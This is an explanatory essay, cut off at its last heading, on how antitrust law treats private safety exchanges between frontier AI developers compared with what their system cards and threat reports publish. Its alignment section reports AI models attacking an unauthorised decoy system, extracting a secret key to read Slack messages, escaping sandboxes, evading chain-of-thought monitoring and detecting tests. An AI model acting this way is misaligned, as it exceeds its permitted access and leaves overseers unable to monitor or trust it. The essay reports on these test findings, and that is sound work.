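# Private AI safety exchanges and the public record: system cards, threat reports and antitrust law

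## What is being compared, and why does antitrust law care?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The main American ones are Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and xAI (called SpaceXAI in recent press coverage). They publish a good deal about the dangers of their models and how they handle them, and some also share safety information with each other privately. Under antitrust law, which protects competition between businesses, a company usually risks little by repeating public information to a rival and more by sharing current, confidential information about itself. The antitrust risk of these private exchanges therefore depends on what they include that the public documents leave out.

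The developers are commercial rivals. They sell subscriptions and paid access to their models to many of the same customers, and they bid for the same researchers. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, a survey of the legal questions, Felstead (2025) pointed to their multi-billion-dollar valuations and growing pay packages, and argued that this rivalry could lead companies to skimp on safety to keep up with one another. He wants them to cooperate, partly because a developer that hears about a rival's accident can avoid repeating it. But antitrust enforcers are suspicious of cooperation between rivals, and in 2024 Anthropic asked the US government for guidance on what AI companies may do together.

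### What developers publish and what they share

A system card, which some firms call a "model card", is a document that a developer publishes with a model to report its capabilities, risk test results and safeguards. OpenAI's March 2023 card for GPT-4 described an outside group's tests of whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help. The group found it ineffective at doing so.

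A threat report is a developer's account of how people misused its models and how it responded. In one from August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal who had used its coding tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for instance, has "High" and "Critical" levels, called capability thresholds, for the ability to carry out cyberattacks, with stricter safeguards at the higher level.

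In a private safety exchange, developers share safety information that outsiders cannot read, as members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, agreed to do in March 2025. Some cooperation is partly private and partly public. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models and then published the findings. They tested only models already released to the public, and *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) offers a reasonable guess that fear of regulators may have been the reason.

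The public baseline is everything rivals and customers can already read about a developer's safety work. The unpublished remainder is anything else a private exchange would convey.

### What Section 1 prohibits

The main American rule on dealings between rivals is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which makes illegal every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. Nearly every contract restrains somebody, so courts apply the section only to unreasonable restraints. Justia's *Antitrust Law Cases Outline* explains that the section covers two or more parties acting together, not one business acting alone. Felstead notes that rivals do not break it merely by watching each other and adjusting, as firms in a small market tend to do.

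A proposal for pausing AI development shows how much turns on the agreement. In 2023 the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett described four ways for developers to stop work after a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, and Felstead considered how each would fare:

- If a developer stops of its own accord, under nothing more than public pressure, there is no agreement and little for Section 1 to catch.
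- If several developers sign a contract to stop whenever one of them finds a dangerous capability, they are agreeing to limit what they produce, and Felstead sees a considerable legal risk.
- If each developer signs separately with the same auditor and promises to stop when the auditor reports a failure anywhere, one firm's failed test still holds back another firm's product. Felstead thinks that an independent auditor and objective tests would give the developers at least an arguable defence.
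- If a law orders the pause, compliance does not violate antitrust law.

The risk is considerable in the contract case because courts treat some agreements between rivals as illegal per se, meaning that they condemn that kind of agreement without examining its actual effects. Agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output ordinarily fall into this category. Good intentions are no defence, and the Justice Department can prosecute such agreements as crimes.

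Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the competitive benefits. The challenger has to show actual or likely harm, for example by pointing to the firms' market power and the nature of the restraint. The firms then have to offer a justification related to competition. Courts use this approach in most American antitrust cases.

It is less clear how much a safety benefit counts in that weighing. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities. Several thought the rule of reason could handle genuine safety cooperation. One objected to letting agencies or courts offset lost competition with benefits of another kind, and said that a 1978 Supreme Court decision, *National Society of Professional Engineers*, arguably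 forbids it. In that case, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by saying that low bids would lead to unsafe structures, and the Court rejected the defence. The two positions probably conflict less than they seem to. Developers who share a fix for a security hole can say that it makes all their products better, which is a competitive benefit in the usual sense. The engineers' defence failed because it treated less competition as good for the public.

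The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) share civil enforcement of antitrust law, but state attorneys general can also sue. According to a plain-language FTC guide, private parties harmed by a violation can sue for triple damages. Companies therefore still face legal risk even if federal officials signal approval. In September 2026, Scripps News reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) that a new suit accused the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers. The suit followed an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that called on the industry to pace itself. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX endorsed the essay. According to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Collusion* (2026), the plaintiffs treat such calls as an unlawful agreement and want governments to make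 the binding safety rules. They have not proved their allegations in court.

That suit concerns an alleged agreement about pace. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that such agreements raise significant Sherman Act problems because a challenger can characterise them as agreements to restrict output or slow innovation. Two developers who tell each other about a new jailbreak (a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) have made no promise about what they will produce or when, so their exchange needs a separate analysis.

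### How sharing information can break the law by itself

Suppose four firms sell much the same thing and each has to set next month's price. None knows what the others will do, and a firm that keeps its price high may lose customers to one that cuts. This uncertainty does much to keep prices down. Now suppose the firms share their plans. If they see that nobody intends to cut, they can all leave their prices alone. Customers then pay more, even though no firm has promised the others anything. The same goes for output and new products. A firm that knows its rivals have no new products coming has less reason to hurry with its own.

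*Roundtable on Information Exchanges Between Competitors Under Competition Law* (2010), a note from the U.S. delegation to the OECD, describes two ways American courts treat these exchanges. An exchange can serve as circumstantial evidence of a hidden agreement to fix prices or divide the market, and the per se rule then applies to that agreement. The exchange can also be the violation itself, as the Supreme Court held in 1969 in a case about cardboard box makers who gave each other their latest prices on request. Section 1 still requires concerted action in the second situation, but the arrangement to swap information supplies it. Courts generally judge the exchange under the rule of reason, so it can also be lawful, and even good for competition.

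The corresponding European Union rule, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements. According to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026), this allows EU enforcers to pursue collusion through pricing software without proving a formal agreement.

### What makes information competitively sensitive

Competitively sensitive information is non-public information that helps rivals predict or match a firm's prices, output, products or plans. Hughes Hubbard's *Avoiding Antitrust Pitfalls During Pre-Merger Negotiations and Due Diligence* reports that the FTC includes current and future prices, costs and strategic plans in this category, along with future product offerings and expansion plans. Enforcers also worry less about last year's sales figures than about next year's plans, and less about an average across many firms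 than about one firm's own numbers.

The U.S. delegation to the OECD added that, apart from its content, an exchange is more suspect when the industry has few firms, when rivals talk directly instead of through an intermediary, when they do so often, and when they have no safeguards to keep sensitive material from leaking between them. Frontier AI has few firms, which counts against an exchange whatever the developers share. The delegation drew partly on guidelines that the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew in December 2024 as outdated, so companies can no longer rely on the safe harbours in them (conditions under which enforcers would not normally challenge an exchange). The court decisions the delegation described do not depend on those guidelines.

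A 2014 FTC post describes a case in which the chief executives of two hair-transplant companies told each other about future products, price floors, discounts and expansion plans. The FTC charged that this violated the FTC Act, which bans unfair methods of competition. It concluded that the exchange reduced each side's uncertainty about what the other would do and served no legitimate business purpose. By contrast, FTC staff did not object when money-transfer companies wanted a shared database of agents they had dropped for breaking the law or company policy. The list was unlikely to help anyone coordinate on price and could make it cheaper to comply with money-laundering rules.

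The launch date of an unreleased AI model is a clear example of competitively sensitive information, and Felstead lists projected release dates among the material that could make a safety collaboration risky. A developer that learns in January that its closest rival will launch in March can delay a price cut until then. If it learns that the rival has slipped to September, it can postpone its own release or keep its prices up through the summer. Customers lose in either case and never find out why. Once the rival has announced the date publicly, a developer gains no advantage from hearing it privately.

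Most safety information is less competitively sensitive than a launch date. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a legal briefing, separates discrete threat indicators (technical traces of an attack or attacker), vulnerabilities and incident reports from discussion of capabilities, release timing, training investment and the pace of innovation, which it treats as more competitively sensitive. In practice, one message may contain both kinds of information. A warning that an unreleased model has become good at breaking into computer systems also reveals to a rival that the model exists and roughly how strong it is.

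### The argument to test

Companies and their lawyers could draw a reassuring conclusion from all this. In its simplest form, the argument has three steps:

1. Information that is already public carries little antitrust risk.
2. Frontier developers already publish much of their safety information.
3. So only the unpublished remainder of a private exchange can be competitively sensitive.

Strictly, the conclusion depends only on the claim about public information. The more the developers publish, the less remains for a legal adviser to worry about. The word "can" also matters, because secret information may be of no use to a competitor.

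**Public information carries little risk.** Support for this claim would come from court decisions and official letters in which public availability made a difference. *Dealing with Customers and Suppliers*, a chapter in a handbook of antitrust questions, describes a 1997 letter in which the Justice Department called the threat to competition "attenuated" where the prices at issue were already public. The U.S. delegation to the OECD wrote that the risk "seems low" for such information, though it treated public availability as one factor among several. Cases in which firms broke the law through public statements, or in which compiling scattered public facts for rivals helped them coordinate, would count against the claim.

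The claim that developers already publish much of their safety information can be tested by comparing the published documents with what developers would want to tell each other. It holds to the extent that system cards and threat reports describe test results, incidents and safeguards in enough detail for another developer to act on, without replacing the specifics with summaries or redacting important passages. Timing also matters, because a system card published on launch day doesn't help a developer that needed the warning two months earlier.

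**Only the remainder can be sensitive.** The remainder is the information that developers share privately and that is missing from the public baseline. This claim can be tested by asking whether each item in the remainder would help a rival predict prices, products or plans. If the remainder includes release dates and the abilities of unreleased models, the claim is right about where the danger lies. If it is mostly attackers' account patterns and network addresses, the claim may be true but give developers little reason to keep quiet. The claim would be false if something in the public baseline could also harm competition.

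## Why does antitrust law treat published information as lower risk?

A company that publishes its prices informs its customers as well as its rivals. Customers can compare sellers and switch to a cheaper one, and a business thinking of entering the market can judge whether it would be profitable. If the company instead emails the same prices only to its rivals, the rivals become more certain of one another's behaviour and customers learn nothing. *Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026), a staff background paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), says that benefits are expected mostly where information reaches people outside the group of competitors, and are less clear-cut where rivals tell only each other.

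Published information also poses less risk because hearing a public fact, such as an already announced launch date, again in private doesn't change a rival's expectations.

The economist George Stigler argued in 1964 that firms trying to keep prices high together have to settle on a price, notice when somebody undercuts it, and punish whoever does. Secrecy makes all of this harder. Suppose two firms each sell 1,000 units a month at $10, and each unit costs $6 to make, so each firm earns $4,000. One of them quietly offers $9 and takes 600 units of sales from the other. It now earns 1,600 × $3 = $4,800 a month, $800 more than before, until its rival finds out and matches the price. Then each firm sells 1,000 units again and earns $3,000. A cut that goes unnoticed for six months brings in an extra $4,800, but one that the rival matches the next day only loses money. If the firms send each other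 their prices every night, neither has much reason to cut, and customers go on paying $10.

Publication also helps rivals spot a price cut. But it lets more customers hear about the cut and switch, which makes cutting more profitable while it lasts. So publication can raise or lower prices, depending on how quickly rivals respond.

### What the courts have decided

The Supreme Court first dealt with this in two cases about wood, four years apart, and decided them in opposite ways.

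In *American Column & Lumber Co. v. United States* (1921), about 365 hardwood producers, with roughly a third of national output, ran what their trade association called an "Open Competition Plan". Members sent the association daily sales reports, along with their price lists, stocks and expected production. The association sent back detailed digests and held regular meetings, and its analyst urged members not to overproduce. Prices rose steeply, and the Court found a violation of Section 1. The producers had argued that their reports were like the market reports newspapers print for other commodities. The majority answered that newspaper reports reach both buyers and sellers, while these went only to sellers. Justice Louis Brandeis wrote in dissent that the association had kept nothing from buyers and had filed copies of its reports with the Justice Department and the FTC. The majority and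 the dissent disagreed about whether the information was public, but both treated the question as relevant.

The makers of maple, beech and birch flooring fared better in *Maple Flooring Manufacturers' Association v. United States* (1925). Their association had 22 members and circulated average costs, freight rates, stocks and the prices of past sales. The data covered completed transactions and did not link figures to individual members, and the trade press published it. The record contained no proof that the members had agreed on prices or output, and the Court found no violation. Market share can't explain the different results, since the flooring makers had about 70 percent of national production, far more than the hardwood producers. The flooring association circulated less revealing information to a wider audience, and nobody was using it to press members to limit production.

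The cardboard box makers in *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969) had no such reporting system. The eighteen companies made about 90 percent of box shipments from plants in the Southeast. When one of them wanted the latest price that a rival had charged or quoted to a particular customer, it asked that rival, and it expected to answer similar requests in return. It asked only when it couldn't find the price elsewhere, so the companies were exchanging prices that other sources left out. The companies' boxes were much alike, and a company that learned a rival's price usually matched it rather than undercutting it. Justice William O. Douglas concluded that the exchange had kept prices within a narrow range. The Court held it unlawful even though prices had been falling and new makers had been entering the market.

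The opinion left lawyers unsure whether every exchange of prices was now illegal per se. In *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1978), the Court said that such exchanges were not. Makers of gypsum board, or drywall, had been phoning one another to check what a rival was offering a customer. Federal law on price discrimination lets a seller give one customer a special price to match a competitor's offer, and the companies said they needed the calls to confirm that such offers were real. The Court rejected this excuse but upheld the reversal of their criminal convictions, because the trial judge had told jurors to presume an intent to fix prices from the effect on prices. In a footnote that judges still quote, the Court told courts to look above all at the structure of the industry and the nature of the information, and said that exchanges of current prices have the greatest potential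 for harm.

In *Todd v. Exxon Corp.* (2001), the federal appeals court in New York broke those two headings into more specific questions. Roberta Todd, a geologist at Exxon, alleged that 14 oil and petrochemical companies had held down salaries by surveying one another's pay and meeting to discuss the results. Together they employed 80 to 90 percent of the industry's managerial, professional and technical staff. Judge Sonia Sotomayor asked how prone the market was to coordination, how old the data were, how specific they were, and whether the companies had made them public. The surveys covered current salaries and future pay budgets. Employees saw none of the data, so they could not use them to ask for a rise or to pick a better-paying employer. The court reinstated the suit, which a trial judge had dismissed, without deciding whether Todd's allegations were true. The case is relevant to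 frontier developers because they compete for researchers as well as for customers, and pay can be as sensitive as price.

### Why each factor matters

Old data are less useful for catching a firm that undercuts the others, because the firm has already profited by the time the others see the data. The OECD's staff add that a regular exchange is more worrying than a single disclosure of the same content, because it lets firms keep monitoring one another.

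**Specificity.** One firm's own figures reveal its conduct directly. An average hides them, but only if enough firms contribute. If two hospitals learn that their average charge for a procedure is $100, the one that charges $90 knows that the other charges $110. The problem can also arise with more firms. In a 2020 model, the economists Yu Awaya and Vijay Krishna showed that total sales figures alone can support near-perfect collusion if firms can infer their rivals' behavior from them.

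In *Todd*, Sotomayor wrote that publication is one of the main ways sharing data can help competition, because buyers can use the data to compare what is on offer. Courts are therefore more likely to approve an exchange that the public can see.

According to the OECD's staff, exchanging information is riskier where a few similar firms sell much the same product, demand is steady, new firms find it hard to enter, and outsiders can see little of what goes on. Frontier AI has few firms and very high costs of entry. But it changes fast, and its products differ more than commodities such as cardboard boxes do, which makes it harder for firms to use a rival's disclosure to reach a common price. The market is probably riskier than average, but it doesn't have all the features of a high-risk one.

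The risk also depends on what the information is about. The OECD's staff consider technical and operational information, including safety information, generally lower risk as long as it is unrelated to the things firms coordinate on.

### The safety zones that enforcers withdrew

For 30 years American companies could check an exchange against numbers. The Justice Department and the FTC published guidance for health care in 1993 and revised it in 1996, and it included a "safety zone" for surveys of prices and costs. The agencies said that, barring extraordinary circumstances, they would not challenge a survey that met these conditions:

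- A third party, such as a consultant, a government agency or a trade association, ran the survey.
- The data that providers contributed were more than three months old.
- At least five providers supplied the data behind each statistic.
- No provider accounted for more than 25 percent of any statistic, by weight.
- Recipients could not work out from the results what any particular provider charged or paid.

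The conditions follow the reasoning in the court cases. The third party kept raw figures away from rivals, the three-month delay made the data less useful for monitoring, and the limits on numbers and weight kept participants from working out a rival's figures by subtraction, as the two hospitals could. The zone did not require publication, so a survey that only its participants could read still qualified if its data were old and aggregated enough. The zone formally covered only health care, but companies in other industries used it as a guide.

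The Justice Department withdrew the guidance in February 2023 and the FTC followed in July. In Financier Worldwide's *Antitrust and information exchange* (2025), two lawyers at Axinn wrote that the department had cited machine learning and algorithms, which can draw more out of old and averaged data than anyone could in 1993. They complained that the department had issued nothing to replace the guidance. They also described lawsuits challenging benchmarking reports that contain only historic, aggregated and anonymised data, which most lawyers had thought harmless. One suit, from October 2024, targets hotel reports that had been on sale for 35 years. Filing a suit does not establish that a practice is illegal, though. At the time of the article, no plaintiff had yet gathered the evidence to prove the broadest of the new theories, that companies agree with one another when they knowingly give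 confidential data to the same pricing service.

In December 2024 the agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration among competitors, which dated from 2000. The FTC's two Republican commissioners voted against the withdrawal, partly because it came weeks before a new administration. The guidelines had judged the risk of sharing information by its subject, age and specificity, much as the courts do. They also had their own safety zone, for collaborations whose members together held no more than 20 percent of each affected market. The leading frontier developers would almost certainly have exceeded that share, so losing the safety zone mattered less to them than losing an official explanation they could point to when designing an exchange. Neither withdrawal affected a 2014 statement on sharing cybersecurity information. In 2026 the agencies were consulting the public on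 new collaboration guidance.

Neither withdrawal made any conduct illegal. A judge can still find that sharing old, aggregated and public data did no harm, but a company now has to make that argument itself.

### When is information "genuinely public"?

American courts ask whether information is public without defining the term closely. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors define information as genuinely public if all competitors and customers can get it equally easily, measured by cost. If outsiders would have to spend more to obtain the information than the companies exchanging it do, it isn't genuinely public, even if anyone can see it.

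The Commission's earlier guidelines, from 2010, included an example in which the four companies that own all the petrol stations in a country tell one another their current prices by phone. The companies argue that this can't matter because every station displays its prices on a large board. The Commission disagreed, because anyone who wanted the same information without the phone calls would have to drive around the whole country repeatedly to read the boards. The complete, current list of prices was therefore not public, even though each price was.

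By that standard, a system card that anyone can download for free is genuinely public, and two developers who discuss its contents are exchanging no new information. The answer is less obvious if several developers hire someone to review everything they have published and send them a weekly comparison that customers can't get. The comparison would contain only public facts, but outsiders would have to do a lot of work to reproduce it.

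The Commission also warns that an exchange can do harm even where much is already public, if it further reduces the uncertainty that remains. OECD staff write that extra disclosures may have limited effect in a market where rivals can already see most of what the others do. Both can be true, because the effect depends on which information was missing. Suppose sellers publish their list prices but negotiate discounts in private. The discounts are a small part of the information about the market, but sellers compete on them, so a seller who learned its rivals' discounts would know nearly everything it needed. Sharing the colour of next year's packaging, which is also missing from the public record, would change nothing. A private exchange is therefore not necessarily safe just because it adds little to what is already public.

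EU law is also stricter than US law about exchanges of plainly secret information. In 2019 the Portuguese competition authority fined 14 banks €225 million for exchanging confidential information, including their planned credit spreads, the margin a bank adds when setting a lending rate. It did not allege that they had fixed prices. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed in 2024 that such an exchange can be a restriction "by object", so the authority doesn't have to prove an actual effect on the market. An American court would generally apply the rule of reason to such an exchange and require some proof of harm.

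### Public information that hurt customers

Public information can still do harm. In Denmark, publishing prices seems to have raised them. To help buyers, the authorities published the prices that individual firms were actually charging for ready-mixed concrete in three regions. Average prices of the reported grades rose by 15 to 20 percent within a year. The economists Svend Albæk, Peter Møllgaard and Per Overgaard concluded in 1997 that publication had probably weakened competition, and Denmark later dropped the requirement. The figures were current and specific to each firm, and a few firms dominated the market, so publicity was the only one of the usual risk-lowering factors present. Customers were harmed, but nobody alleged a cartel, and there was no agreement among the producers to prosecute.

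Publication is lower risk for a legal reason as well as economic ones. Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires concerted action, and a company does not agree to anything merely by publishing something on its own initiative. Companies can still use public announcements to signal to one another, so published information can harm competition even when it carries little legal risk.

Norwegian authorities did find an infringement in a case where three large grocery groups let each other's "price hunters" collect shelf prices in their shops and shared the results several times a day. The groups said that any shopper could read the prices, and that the prices were current, not future. The Norwegian Competition Authority answered that a chain had little to gain from cutting a price when its rivals could match the cut within hours. It fined the groups 4.9 billion kroner in 2024, and an appeals tribunal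 upheld the decision. No shopper could have assembled the data so fast, so the case seems similar to that of the petrol stations. It is better evidence than the Danish prices on private exchanges, because the authorities penalised an arrangement between rivals to share public facts.

Technology is making more public information useful to rivals. The OECD's staff argue that the old presumption in favour of public information rested on the assumption that much of it was no use for watching rivals in real time. Automated price monitoring has weakened that assumption. One study of German petrol stations found that pricing algorithms increased margins only where at least two local rivals used them. The staff expect large language models to go further, by making it easy to turn regulatory filings, earnings calls and trade press into intelligence about competitors. System cards are also long public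 documents that a language model can read in seconds. However, if every rival can already extract everything from a published document, a private conversation about it adds even less.

A court may also reject a case that looks strong on these factors. Spain's competition authority decided in 2019 that three cigarette makers had broken the law by receiving one another's daily sales figures from a shared wholesaler. The data were detailed and close to real time, but Spain's National Court set the decision aside. It found the figures mainly logistical and said the authority had not shown how the market would have developed without them.

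### Two hotel cases and a rent algorithm

Recent American cases test the distinction between public and non-public data most directly, because two appeals courts considered claims about the same pricing software. Rainmaker, a company that the software firm Cendyn acquired in 2019, made the software to recommend room rates to hotels. Guests sued over its use in Las Vegas and Atlantic City.

In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, Bea (2025), writing for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the dismissal of the Las Vegas suit. Each hotel had given the software its own confidential prices and occupancy figures, but the plaintiffs did not allege that the software used one hotel's confidential data to advise another. The software also collected competitors' public prices and used them in its recommendations, which was not enough to make the contracts unlawful.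 Bea compared the software to a market research firm. If several hotels buy the same study and learn that guests like to sleep late, they may all start charging for late check-out, but they still compete for guests. In a footnote, he added that the analysis might change if Cendyn had shared each hotel's confidential information with the others.

The Atlantic City plaintiffs did allege that casino-hotels continuously supplied current, non-public prices and occupancy data, and that the software drew on all of it to recommend a rate to each hotel. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), the Third Circuit, the appeals court that covers New Jersey, revived their suit after a lower court had dismissed it. The hotels allegedly accepted the recommended rate 90 percent of the time. In 2022 they rented 5 percent fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25 percent more for them, which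 looked odd because casinos earn most of their money from gambling and so have good reason to fill their rooms. The court wrote that there is rarely a legitimate reason to give competitors the benefit of such data in circumstances like these. It also drew on an argument by Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting chair of the FTC, that if a person can't collect everyone's confidential pricing plans and then tell each of them what to charge, an algorithm probably can't either.

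Several law firms have drawn a rule from the pair. Holland & Knight (2026) described an emerging consensus that claims of an agreement among users can survive if competitors' non-public data went into a common pool, and fail if it did not. Mayer Brown went too far when it wrote that no antitrust theory holds if a tool works on each client's data independently. Bea began his opinion by saying that hotels would undoubtedly break the law if they agreed among themselves to follow a third party's recommendations, and this would be so even if the third party looked only at public prices.

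Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) explains that the two cases differed in their legal theories as well as their data. The Atlantic City guests argued that the hotels had agreed with one another through Cendyn, which lawyers call a "hub-and-spoke" arrangement. The Las Vegas guests had abandoned that claim on appeal and were left arguing that the separate licence contracts were themselves harmful. The Third Circuit decided only that the Atlantic City allegations were plausible. It accepted them as true for that purpose and made no finding about how the software works. The cases are therefore good evidence that judges care whether data are non-public, but weaker evidence that this alone decides the outcome.

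The Justice Department's proposed settlement with RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents to landlords, also restricts the use of non-public information and is less strict about older data. The department alleged that RealPage used competing landlords' confidential data to push rents up. Under terms proposed in November 2025, RealPage would have to stop using competitors' non-public, sensitive data when it generates recommendations. It could still train its models on such data if they were at least 12 months old and did not come from active leases. The terms would also limit how local some of its models could be and require a court-appointed monitor. They were still awaiting a judge's approval in May 2026, and a settlement does not bind other courts, but this one helps show what the department considers dangerous.

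Under a settlement proposed that month, Agri Stats, which compiles data for meat processors, would stop reporting individual companies' non-public production costs and stop providing pricing data. It would have to make most of the information it still distributed available on reasonable terms to anyone in the United States, including the businesses that buy the meat, because the department wanted buyers to see the same information as sellers.

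### A working test

Taken together, the cases and guidelines support four questions about any piece of information that one competitor gives another:

| Question | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Who can get it? | Public: anyone, as easily as the companies sharing it | Secret: only the competitors |
| How old is it? | Old: nobody would still use it to make a decision | Current: it describes the market now |
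| How specific is it? | Aggregated: nobody can work out one firm's figures | Firm-specific: it reveals what one company is doing |
| Which way does it point? | Backward-looking: what a company has done | Forward-looking: what a company intends to do |

It is easy to confuse how old information is with whether it concerns the future. A company's plan for next year is forward-looking even if the company wrote it 18 months ago, while its current price is up to date but isn't a plan. Intentions are usually the most sensitive information, because knowing a rival's plans removes the uncertainty that makes firms compete.

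There is no formula for combining the answers. Information that is public, old, aggregated and backward-looking is about the safest to exchange, while a secret, current, firm-specific plan about prices or products is the most dangerous. Most real exchanges fall in between, and their risk depends heavily on the subject of the information and the structure of the market. There is also no longer a fixed age at which information counts as old. OECD staff report that the Commission's 2010 guidelines treated a company's data as historic after a year, but that under the 2023 version this depends on how often firms in the industry negotiate and how long their contracts last. In a market where developers release new models every few months, information may go out of date much faster than in the cement industry.

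Suppose one developer privately tells another how it fixed a flaw in a model it retired last year. The information is secret and firm-specific, but it is old and gives the rival little help in predicting prices or products. If the developer instead says that the flaw has turned up in its next model and will delay the launch by two months, the rival has learned a secret, current and firm-specific fact about a future launch.

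## What do system cards disclose, and what do they leave out?

Most of the public baseline is in developers' system cards, some of which are now as long as books. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, has more than 200 pages. The two are versions of the same model. Anyone can use Fable, but organisations have to apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity.

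Two other cards came out the same month. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the company's flagship, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Opus 5.5, which performs about as well as Fable 5.1 on most work. Anthropic announced the next version of its top model on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

### Verdicts on capability thresholds

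Both companies start with the results that matter most under their safety frameworks. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged that Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, because it still had several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. The company also judged that the model was far from replacing its researchers, and that AI had not yet caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its development work.

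OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. The company wrote that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

A rival therefore learns which thresholds each model has crossed and roughly why, but has a harder time learning where a threshold lies. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic that its newest model fell short of CB-2, but complained that outsiders couldn't tell what score would have changed that conclusion. In his view, Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then makes an intuitive judgment. If he is right, a competitor can't use Anthropic's results to find out whether its own model has crossed the threshold.

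Mowshowitz disputed the verdict on AI research, arguing that Anthropic should have treated the threshold as crossed. A few days before he wrote, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Every competitor can now read that estimate, though a cautious lawyer might have expected Anthropic to keep such information private.

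### Biology and cybersecurity

In one biological test of Mythos 5.2, teams of experts had 16 hours to produce a research plan with the model's help. One scenario involved phages, viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken the teams 15 working days without the model. The estimate for work done with Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. But no plan scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic wrote that the model was good at reviewing literature and analysing data, and poor at judging whether an idea was new.

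A rival can learn from these results how much help the model gives and where it fails. The results also depend on the setup. The teams reported serious practical problems, some of them caused by the tools around the model, and the same model might have done better with better tools. This is a general difficulty in measuring dangerous capabilities, because testers have to draw out the most a model can do. A low score can mean that the model is weak or that the testers didn't try hard enough.

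A rival could not repeat the exercise without the full instructions to the teams and the marking scheme. Developers have good reasons to hold back material like this, because detailed tasks about weapons could help somebody build one, and test questions lose their value if they end up in the next model's training data.

Cyber scores are easier to interpret because several of the tests are available to more than one company. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench and 42.4 percent on ExploitGym, and Anthropic used both benchmarks for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also has its own test, in which a model looks for 1,829 security flaws that others had already found and published. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos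 5.2 found 89.6 percent of them, and that Opus 5.5 found 81.3 percent with its safeguards switched off.

Anthropic has also disclosed some of how it produces or avoids such results. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* notes that the company deliberately did not train that earlier model on cybersecurity tasks. This made the model less dangerous, so Anthropic could give it filters that block requests 85 percent less often than Fable's. Competitors can learn a product strategy from this disclosure as well as a safety measure.

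### Alignment

Alignment is the extent to which a model does what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. The alignment tests in system cards often follow up accidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then took some of the hardest tasks in ExploitGym and planted a second copy of the answer in a nearby system that the model had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, attacked this decoy in 55.4 percent of runs. Astra never attacked it, and solved the assigned task honestly in 1.3 percent of runs.

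OpenAI warned that this result doesn't mean Astra would respect every limit, and described cases in which it hadn't. The company replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with each model and found 34 serious violations by Astra and 73 by Sol. In one case, a user asked Astra to look into duplicate notifications, and it extracted a secret key from a running service and used the key to read Slack messages.

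Anthropic ran a comparable test with more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running software. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of them, Mythos 5.1 in 21 percent and Mythos 5 in 39 percent.

The most useful passage in the Astra card for other developers may be its report that OpenAI found the model's reasoning harder to monitor. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, in what researchers call a chain of thought, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. Astra was less likely to write down incriminating reasoning, and it sometimes evaded monitoring when OpenAI instructed it to. OpenAI also reported that Astra's control over its written reasoning grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model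 learns from rewards. The company was fairly confident that it had not caused this by rewarding or penalising what the model wrote in its reasoning, and it largely ruled out changes to the model's architecture as the cause. The effect coincided with a growing ability to solve problems without written reasoning.

A competitor that sees the same thing in its own model can rule out some explanations faster. To find the cause, it would probably have to compare training methods with OpenAI in much more detail than the card gives.

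Good alignment scores are also weaker evidence if a model behaves well because it has detected a test. OpenAI found signs of this in Astra's reasoning in 9.6 percent of the replayed coding tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol. Anthropic reported that its 5.2 models expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, and said this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict.

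### Outside testers

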